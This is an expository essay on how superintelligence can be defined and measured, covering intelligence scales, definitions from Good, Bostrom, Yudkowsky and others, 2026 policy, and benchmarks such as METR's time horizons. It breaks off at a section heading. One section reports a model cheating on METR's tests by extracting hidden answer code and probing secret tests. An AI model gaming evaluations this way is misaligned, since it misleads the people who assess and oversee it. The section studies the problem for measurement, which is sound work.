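No predictor program can beat every evader, because an evader can run a copy of the predictor and choose the opposite digit. But this takes more computing time than the predictor uses. A predictor can beat every evader that stays within some time limit. It does this by searching for a program that fits the evader's choices so far and predicting that program's next choice. Hibbard sorted evaders into numbered levels by how quickly their computing time grows as the game goes on. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it beats every evader.

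Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, keep the idea of using growth rates but call the numbering of levels "somewhat arbitrary". They also prove that ordinary numbers can't measure growth rates if faster growth always gets a higher score and the scores have no upper limit. For example, each of the functions n, n², n³ and so on eventually outgrows the one before, and 2ⁿ eventually outgrows them all, passing n¹⁰ for good at n = 59. If n scores 1, n² scores 2, n³ scores 3 and so on, then 2ⁿ would need a score higher than every whole number.

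They describe several alternatives:

- **Big-O classes.** A predictor belongs to the class O(n²) if it beats every evader whose computing time grows no faster than a multiple of n². It can belong to many classes at once, so it doesn't get a single score.
- **Ordinals.** One version gives the function n the level ω, n² the level ω² and nⁿ the level ω^ω. Another version uses much faster-growing functions, so it can score more intelligent predictors but makes coarser distinctions.
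- **Hyperreal numbers.** These extend ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. To compare two functions, every whole number n "votes" for the one that is larger at n, and a rule decides which sets of votes win. Mathematicians have proved that suitable rules exist, but also that nobody can construct one explicitly.

None of these measures is practical. Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can always determine which of two predictors scores higher on Hibbard's original measure, and their own versions aren't computable either. They suggest testing an artificial general intelligence by telling it to play as the predictor, but admit that it might be bad at this game and still be very intelligent in other ways.

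### Claims that need more than an order

Some claims about superintelligence need only an order, but others need equal steps or a true zero.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A machine is more intelligent than every person | An order |
| Each machine designs a more intelligent one | An order |
| The latest model is a bigger advance than the one before | A comparison of gaps |
| AI intelligence is increasing by the same amount each year | Equal steps |
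| AI is ten times as intelligent as people | Equal steps and a true zero |
| AI intelligence is growing exponentially | Equal steps and a true zero |
| AI intelligence will go to infinity by a certain date | A choice among measures that aren't similar |

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes the hypothesis it criticises as the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average person. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this claim has no definite meaning without a ratio scale for intelligence. I. J. Good argued in 1965 only that machines could design better machines, which requires a ranking but not a ratio scale. But a ranking doesn't show how large the improvements would be, and an endless series of them could still stay below some limit.

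Some researchers avoid the problem by modelling a quantity that already has units. Ord describes models that track how efficiently AI uses computing power. Doubling that efficiency doubles the AI work that the same computers can do, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning. He points out that such a model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than of intelligence.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as "greatly" exceeding people, so applying his definition requires more than a ranking, but not necessarily units. It would be enough to agree that the gap between the machine and the best scientists is larger than, say, the gap between those scientists and an average adult.

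## How can superintelligence be defined without a single score?

An examiner can show that a machine is better than people by comparing them one task at a time, without giving either an intelligence score. Good took this approach in 1965 when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom similarly defined superintelligence in 2014 as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...".

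### Better at every task

One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Suppose a machine takes three tests, each against the best person in that subject.

| | Mathematics | Negotiation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 80 | 90 |
| Best person in the subject | 85 | 70 | 88 |

The machine has the higher total whatever weights the examiner gives the subjects. If sᵢ is the score on task i and wᵢ is the task's weight, which must be positive, then

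Σ wᵢ sᵢ(machine) > Σ wᵢ sᵢ(people)

because every term on the left is at least as large as the matching term on the right, and some are larger. Marking mathematics out of 50 instead of 100 makes no difference either, as long as better work still gets a higher mark. A mathematician and a diplomat who disagree about the importance of their subjects would both put this machine first.

Someone still has to choose the tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, so a machine can dominate people only on a narrower set of tasks. The way tasks are divided also matters, because a machine that translates better than people overall, but worse from Basque into Finnish, does not dominate them if each pair of languages counts as a separate task.

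Strict dominance is also too strong a requirement. Scott Alexander observed that people aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, yet few would hesitate to call people more intelligent. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for such exceptions, but the examiner must then decide how much they count.

### "Virtually all", "greatly" and "of interest"

Whether a machine is better in "virtually all" domains depends on how the examiner divides and weights them, as CeSIA's percentage of tasks does. The weights matter less when the machine's lead is large. Suppose it leads by 40 points out of 100 in most domains and trails by 100 in the exceptions. If e is the exceptions' share of the total weight, the machine is ahead overall when

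40(1 − e) > 100e

or when e is less than 2/7. Examiners could disagree a lot about the weights and still agree on the winner, though the figure of 40 points depends on the marking scale.

A small exception can also matter to a particular argument. If a machine surpassed people at everything except designing machines, Good's prediction that it would design a better successor would fail, even though the machine met Bostrom's definition.

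Saying that a machine "greatly" exceeds humans requires a way to judge the size of its lead, which a ranking can't provide. Some tasks also leave no room for a lead. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can greatly exceed a person who plays perfectly.

The phrase "of interest" excludes trivial tasks that would otherwise prevent any machine from counting as superintelligent. For example, a mother may always be better than any machine at guessing what her son wants for breakfast. Most people would not consider this a task of interest, though the family might.

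### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance across many very general domains far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter. It can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do things that other animals can't.

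Speed is the easiest to measure because time has a unit and a true zero. "Ten times as fast" has a clear meaning if the work is the same. The members of a collective can also be counted, but performance doesn't rise in proportion to their number. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one.

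Quality has no obvious unit, and the guide notes that it isn't clear how to multiply it by ten. So "greatly" has a clear meaning for speed but is hard to define for quality, the form people usually have in mind when they imagine a machine that understands things nobody else can. Bostrom expects that any of the three forms could eventually create the others. If he is right, a machine that is superintelligent only in speed could still lead to one that is superintelligent in quality.

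### Which people does the machine have to beat?

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The second definition gives "greatly" a rough size without a unit, but it requires comparing two very different gaps in intelligence.

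Chalmers also shows how to argue for an intelligence explosion without a measure of general intelligence. He replaces it with any ability that helps a system create other systems with more of the same ability, and skill at designing AI may be one. If other important abilities, such as scientific research, tend to rise with this skill, repeated improvement in AI design would improve them too. Researchers can study each of these links separately. The argument still needs some scale, because Chalmers requires a gain in the chosen ability to produce at least a proportional gain in the ability to create such systems.

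Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind count people instead of points in *Levels of AGI* (2023).

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least at the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
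| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The levels apply separately to narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and to general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is level 5 for a general system. Assigning a level requires only ranking people and machines on each task. But a machine slightly better than the best person gets the same level as one that is far better, so this definition leaves out the requirement that superintelligence "greatly" exceed human performance.

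The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everybody working together. A machine might design a better aircraft than any one engineer could, but a worse one than a company with thousands of engineers could. The ban would begin much earlier if "all humans" means each person separately.

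### No human corrections

Superintelligence can also be defined by whether people can find anything to improve in what a system believes or does. Yudkowsky's AI Alignment Forum wiki entry *Superintelligent* requires a superintelligence to be either optimal or "strongly superhuman" in every cognitive domain, where "strongly superhuman" means better than all people by a significant margin. The definition includes "optimal" because a system that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't do any better.

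Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be efficient relative to people, in both its estimates and its plans. Its estimates are efficient if no person or group can tell which way they are wrong. For example, it might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but nobody should be able to say that its estimate will be 10% too low because it forgot how light hydrogen is, since it would know that too. Yudkowsky compares this to the stock market, where someone without private information can't reliably predict that Microsoft shares will rise 20% in the next six months.

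Its plans are efficient if nobody can think of one that would serve its goals better. If the system chooses plan π₀ and U measures how well an outcome satisfies its goals, no person should be able to find a plan π₁ for which

E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀]

This standard is stricter than winning most of the time. OpenAI Five's play wasn't efficient even within the single game of Dota 2, because members of the public found ways to beat it.

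The advantage of this approach is that the examiner doesn't have to combine scores, because one good correction is enough to show that a system is inefficient. But to judge a plan, the examiner still has to know the system's goals. A system can also be efficient without outperforming people, because they couldn't correct one that merely matched their best estimates and plans. Yudkowsky therefore still needs the "significant margin", and someone has to decide what counts as significant.

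### Better than tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with a whole research field instead of one person. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. To make "superhuman" more concrete, they describe a contest on a single problem:

- The human side consists of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised field or a large corporation.
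- The experts have ten years.
- They use the technology, education and textbooks of 2010.
- The AI has to outperform them reliably, and in less time, perhaps a tenth as much.

The groups are hypothetical, and Genewein and colleagues offer the contest as an informal guide. They chose a high standard partly because the line between one AI and many is unclear. An AI can run as millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing all of them with one person would be strange.

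Genewein and colleagues tie the standard to 2010 technology because tools make people more capable. If doctors start making better diagnoses with an AI program, a machine has to improve just to keep its lead over them. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at anything by building one and letting it do the work. Genewein and colleagues think people couldn't build one in ten years with 2010 technology, and a standard tied to 2010 will be the same in 2040.

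The contest defines "greatly" without a unit of intelligence by measuring the machine's lead in people and years. A group of 20,000 experts does 200,000 person-years of work in a decade. To match that in one year, an AI no better than one of these experts would need 20,000 copies, each working at ten times human speed and coordinating as well as the people do. It couldn't run 200,000 copies at human speed instead, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

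Adding people doesn't always help, so Genewein and colleagues let the human side choose the best group size for each task, even if that is one person. In a chess game, the group would probably let its best player choose the moves.

It is hard to say how high the standard is for research. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and that adding more scientists now achieves almost nothing. If so, 20,000 experts may not be far ahead of a few hundred. Other readers replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. If they are right, the larger group may be far ahead, because the remaining problems need more work. Forum comments can't settle this, but the answer affects how much an AI has to achieve to outperform the group.

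Another difficulty is that Genewein and colleagues rule out building an ASI first but don't say whether the experts can build narrower machines, such as a Go program. The experts start with the technology of 2010 and have ten years to improve it. In reality, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, with the help of faster computers than those of 2010. If the experts can build a strong Go program, the AI has to beat that program as well as the best human player.

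Some tasks also can't be done ten times faster. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, even a superintelligence can't finish it in six months. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to time spent thinking and designing, not waiting.

### When people have nothing to add

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which an AI would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people.

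P(S) is the performance of the AI alone, P(H) is that of the people alone, and P(S + H) is that of both together. A sensible team can ignore the AI when it doesn't help, so P(S + H) is at least P(H). If the AI makes people obsolete, P(S) is about the same as P(S + H), so the AI alone does at least about as well as the people alone.

Another standard requires a superintelligence to outperform human experts and also leave them nothing to contribute. Suppose a machine diagnoses patients better than any team of doctors, but a doctor who checks its work still catches one mistake in every thousand cases. The machine outperforms the doctors without making them obsolete. Genewein and colleagues say this standard could be much higher than outperforming experts, especially if people can use AI to extend their own abilities even after superintelligence exists.

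Genewein and colleagues reject human obsolescence as a definition partly because it encourages a misunderstanding. Even if people could no longer improve the AI's work, they would still have to use the AI to produce things they found worthwhile. The definition would also still need a score, because Genewein and colleagues compare the AI with the human-AI team by general intelligence, in the sense of universal intelligence. An examiner could compare them task by task instead, but would then have to decide how many tasks people could still help with before they no longer counted as obsolete.

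### Four cases

The definitions give different answers about systems that are good in different ways. Consider these four:

- A Go program that beats everybody at Go and can do nothing else.
- An AI that matches the best specialists in every field but never surpasses them.
- An AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything but fails some tasks that most adults find easy, an extreme case of jagged ability.
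- A company with 50,000 employees.

| Definition | Go program | Specialist in every field | Superhuman with gaps | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom | No | Depends on "humans" | Yes, if the gaps are few | No |
| Chalmers's AI++ | No | Probably not | Unclear | No |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | No | No | Probably | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No | Yes, if the gaps are few | No |
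| Yudkowsky | No | No | No | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, contest with experts | No | No, but close | Yes, if the gaps are few | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | No | Probably not | No, if people can fill the gaps | No |

Every definition requires breadth, so AlphaGo, which only plays Go, doesn't qualify as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude it.

A system that matches the best specialist in every field dominates every individual person. A leading physicist ties with it in physics and loses to it in law, medicine and nearly everything else. But the system doesn't surpass the best people at anything, so it fails Good's definition. It meets Bostrom's definition if "humans" means ordinary people, but not if "humans" means the best in each domain. Genewein and colleagues say that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere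 between their definitions of AGI and ASI.

How we classify this AI may also depend on the computers it runs on. If it ran at a thousand times human speed, it would be a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. With enough fast copies, it could match the tens of thousands of experts, and it might surpass them because the copies could directly share what they learned. A definition based only on the quality of its answers would leave out speed and the number of copies.

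The definitions disagree most about an AI with gaps in its abilities. For Good and Yudkowsky, who require superiority everywhere, one real gap disqualifies it. The others allow a few gaps, but counting them is a poor way to judge how much they matter. An AI that miscounts the letters in a word may still be able to run a laboratory, but if it obeys any stranger who claims to be its owner, people could use that one gap to take control of the whole system.

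No company qualifies as superintelligent under these definitions. Most of them cover only machines. Bostrom's allows a collective superintelligence that could consist of people, but it would have to far exceed every existing system, including companies. In the contest with experts, a company this size is roughly what the AI has to beat.

It is less obvious whether a company surpasses one person. It can design an airliner, which nobody could do alone. But *Superintelligence 5* points out that organisations are slower than their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee may react at once, but the company as a whole contributes only the rules and incentives it worked out months earlier. A company can therefore be far better than any individual at some tasks and worse at those that need a quick decision.

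The company also shows a weakness in the human obsolescence definition. If it has grown so large that extra people no longer improve its work, it performs the same with or without them, and so meets every requirement of the definition except being artificial. A system could therefore pass the test without being better than people, because adding more people would not help it.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

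Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel, for instance, remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do.

A machine that surpassed people at every task would be smarter than they are, however many dimensions intelligence has. Boxes have no single correct measure of size either, since one may be taller and another wider. But a box of 30 by 40 by 50 centimetres is bigger than one of 20 by 30 by 40 by any sensible measure, because the smaller one fits inside it. Kelly's conclusion is therefore too strong, though he is right about many pairs of minds. His objection applies to present AI systems, which are better than people at some things and worse at others.

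Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reply to this kind of objection in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that more computing power may not always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they argue that there is an obvious gap between people and chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

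The reply shows that superintelligence is a coherent idea. Whether anyone can build it, and whether one kind of improvement would raise every ability at once, depends on how machines work, so we can't settle either question by definition.

Some critics find a more serious problem in Bostrom's argument. They say that he uses "intelligence" in three senses:

- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do
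- a single quantity that measures general mental ability
- skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end

Each sense supports a different part of the argument. Bostrom models a machine whose intelligence grows faster as it becomes more intelligent, which is easiest to describe if intelligence is a single quantity. He also expects the machine to become good at hacking, persuasion, strategy and research, which follows most easily if it can do everything people do. He says that a very intelligent machine could have an absurd goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. This is easy to believe of a skilled planner, but the critics find it hard to believe of a system that can also think well about moral dilemmas and question its own goals.

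This is a good reason to use one definition throughout. If superintelligence means surpassing people in virtually all domains, it includes hacking and research by definition. Whether the machine could improve itself quickly is a separate question. A defender of Bostrom could reply that it might improve several abilities at once. But progress may then depend on the ability that improves most slowly. If better machines require both better programs and better chips, chip design will eventually hold back an AI that improves only its programs.

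The objection about goals is weaker, because a machine could be excellent at moral philosophy without wanting to act on its conclusions. People who understand ethics deeply sometimes behave badly, so being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee giving it up.

### Can cognitive tasks be separated from physical ones?

Most of these definitions apply only to "cognitive", "intellectual" or "non-physical" tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that such tasks can be separated from physical ones. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she criticises the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She points to research suggesting that even abstract thinking depends closely on the brain's systems for perception and movement.

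Whether an AI surpasses people at "all cognitive tasks" depends on which tasks count as cognitive. In surgery, deciding whether to operate is cognitive and holding the knife is physical, but a surgeon may also notice from the resistance of the tissue that something is wrong and change the plan. If this counts as cognitive, an AI without hands fails. Otherwise, the AI could surpass people at all cognitive tasks and still lack much of what a surgeon knows.

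Mitchell's doubt matters more for borderline tasks than for those central to the definition. Proving theorems, writing programs and planning a military campaign require little movement, even if people first learned to think by moving around. An AI that surpassed everyone at such work could change the world without being able to perform surgery. But anyone who uses the phrase "all cognitive tasks" must also choose which tasks count, and Genewein and colleagues put "cognitive" in quotation marks when they define AGI.

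### An official name for all AI

In the United States, "super intelligence" now also has an official meaning that does not depend on surpassing people. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes his explanation: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful."

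According to the order's full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, "Super Intelligence" means whatever "artificial intelligence" already meant in federal law. That law, Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and it doesn't mention human performance. A spam filter therefore counts as Super Intelligence, as do the Go program and the other two AI systems among the four cases, but not the company.

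This definition applies until a later presidential action or an Act of Congress replaces it. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, puts the deadline in late November and notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. Only Congress can change the definition in the statute, and the order places no duties on private companies.

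Trump has since tried to extend the term beyond the government. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports his claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates publicly traded companies, would soon require it. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details. According to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX adopted the term when discussing their companies' third-quarter results, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI".

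Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September 2026 to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the proposed ban as covering AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The first criterion leaves the usual problem of how to count fields. The second avoids this problem, because it would cover a system that can design a deadly virus even if the system were worse than people at everything else.

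The House bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by the computing power used in training, starting at 10²⁵ operations. Developers can count operations, so this part of the bill needs no measure of intelligence. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained just below the limit two years from now could match one trained today with about nine times as much computing power. The bill would therefore have an official adjust the limit every year.

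## How could a system that outperforms people be measured?

As systems improve, ordinary tests become less useful for checking whether a system is superintelligent, whichever definition we choose. People write the questions, so a system may eventually answer everything they can think of. Tests that compare machines with people can't include tasks that no person can do. And an examiner who knows less than the system may not be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

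### When the questions run out

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI models, and Tier 4 contains the hardest ones. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the only problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that a better model could hardly score higher.

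The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors like these matter more as models improve. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 95%. The examiner may blame the model, because the people who wrote the key were working near the limit of their abilities.

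Harder problems would help for a while. But an answer key usually requires someone to have solved the problem already, so even the hardest question is one a person can answer.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

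METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.
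3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes people t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

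The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

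Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and b, it can produce odd results. As METR (2026) points out, a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Its new successes on hard tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on easier tasks.

Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that they do. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

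The human times are uncertain too. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raises them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

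### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged its task set in January, but only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR needs tasks on both sides of a horizon to locate it. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond the data.

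Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and METR has only one other group of tasks, which take people eight hours. The formula then gives these horizons:

| Success on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 70% | 30 hours |
| 75% | 64 hours |
| 80% | 280 hours |

With 31 tasks in the second group, a difference of five percentage points is only one or two tasks. METR's real calculation uses many task lengths, but it has the same weakness. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that METR more often had to guess how long people would take on long tasks.

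### Three horizons for one model

Models can also cheat on the tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

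Sol's horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The lowest figure is about the same as Opus 4.6's horizon, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of work, is so high because excluding the cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

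None of the three ways to treat cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure shows what the model achieved within the rules, but may underrate a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have done honestly. Counting it as success gives copying an answer the same credit as working it out. METR doesn't consider any of the resulting numbers a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

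### Longer tasks won't be enough

METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; the full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

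In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI completes much shorter tasks there than the chart suggests. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast from METR's chart. METR partly agrees, since its own studies found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. A 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system can replace two days of a researcher's work.

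Even a perfect set of long tasks could include only tasks that people can complete, because other tasks have no human completion time. Ord noted that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system is perfectly reliable at that kind of task. The system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Another system could also be more capable at the same kind of work, by solving harder problems with less computing power.

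### Solutions that a computer can check

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve, so an examiner can recognise a solution that no person could have found. If a system produces a new method for multiplying matrices, anybody can test whether it gives the right result and count the steps to see whether it is faster. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have found faster methods of this kind. They also describe AI runs that discovered nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, confirmed them and drafted fixes.

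Researchers can check mathematical proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Genewein and colleagues note that many of them came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 can be counted as verified results.

A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it does. If a system proved an easier statement that closely resembles a famous conjecture, Lean would accept the proof, and only a careful reader would notice the difference.

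Solved problems are also hard to turn into a score. An old problem, like the Erdős problem that an amateur solved with ChatGPT, may have stayed open because it was very hard or because few people had tried it. A list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. An examiner could choose a list of open problems in advance and report every attempt, which would give a success rate. But nobody knows the highest possible rate, because some of the conjectures may be false or impossible to prove.

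The method also covers only part of what people want from a superintelligence, because a computer that can check a proof in minutes can't check a plan for reducing poverty.

### Contests between systems

In a contest, the examiner needs to know the rules but not the best move, so people can compare two systems that are both far better than they are. AlphaGo Zero, for example, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). From enough results like these, researchers can calculate Elo ratings well above those of any person.

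A single rating can hide serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of their games by tricking KataGo into blunders, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. KataGo beats those same amateurs, so no rating that gives each player one number can describe all three results.

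Most work isn't a game, but systems could set problems for each other, as Italian mathematicians did in the 16th century. In 1535, Antonio Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other 30 problems, and Tartaglia won by solving all of Fior's. Systems could continue such a contest after people ran out of questions. But a system can make a problem hard by hiding a secret in it. For example, it could multiply two huge primes and give the other system only the product to factor. The result would show very little about either system's general intelligence.

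### Looking for contradictions

An examiner who can't check any single answer can still check whether several answers are consistent. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that people will land on Mars by 2040 and a 20% chance that they will do so by 2045. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, because any landing by 2040 is also a landing by 2045. The examiner can spot this error without knowing the outcome or having any expertise in spaceflight.

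Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether models' outputs were consistent with each other in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They found that a chess engine sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. They also asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records, and some of its forecasts showed a record getting worse over time, which is impossible.

Checking a system's answers for contradictions gives a minimum error rate without an answer key. Suppose an examiner asks 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions, where the second question in each pair is the opposite of the first. If the system answers "yes" to both questions in 12 pairs, at least 12 of its 200 answers, or 6%, are wrong.

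Consistency checks can show that a system makes mistakes, but they can't set a maximum on how many it makes. A system that never contradicts itself could be right every time or wrong every time. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat, for example, can give perfectly consistent answers about it. A developer could also train a system to avoid contradictions without making it any more accurate. Consistency checks therefore can't show that a system is better than people.

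### Beating a team of experts

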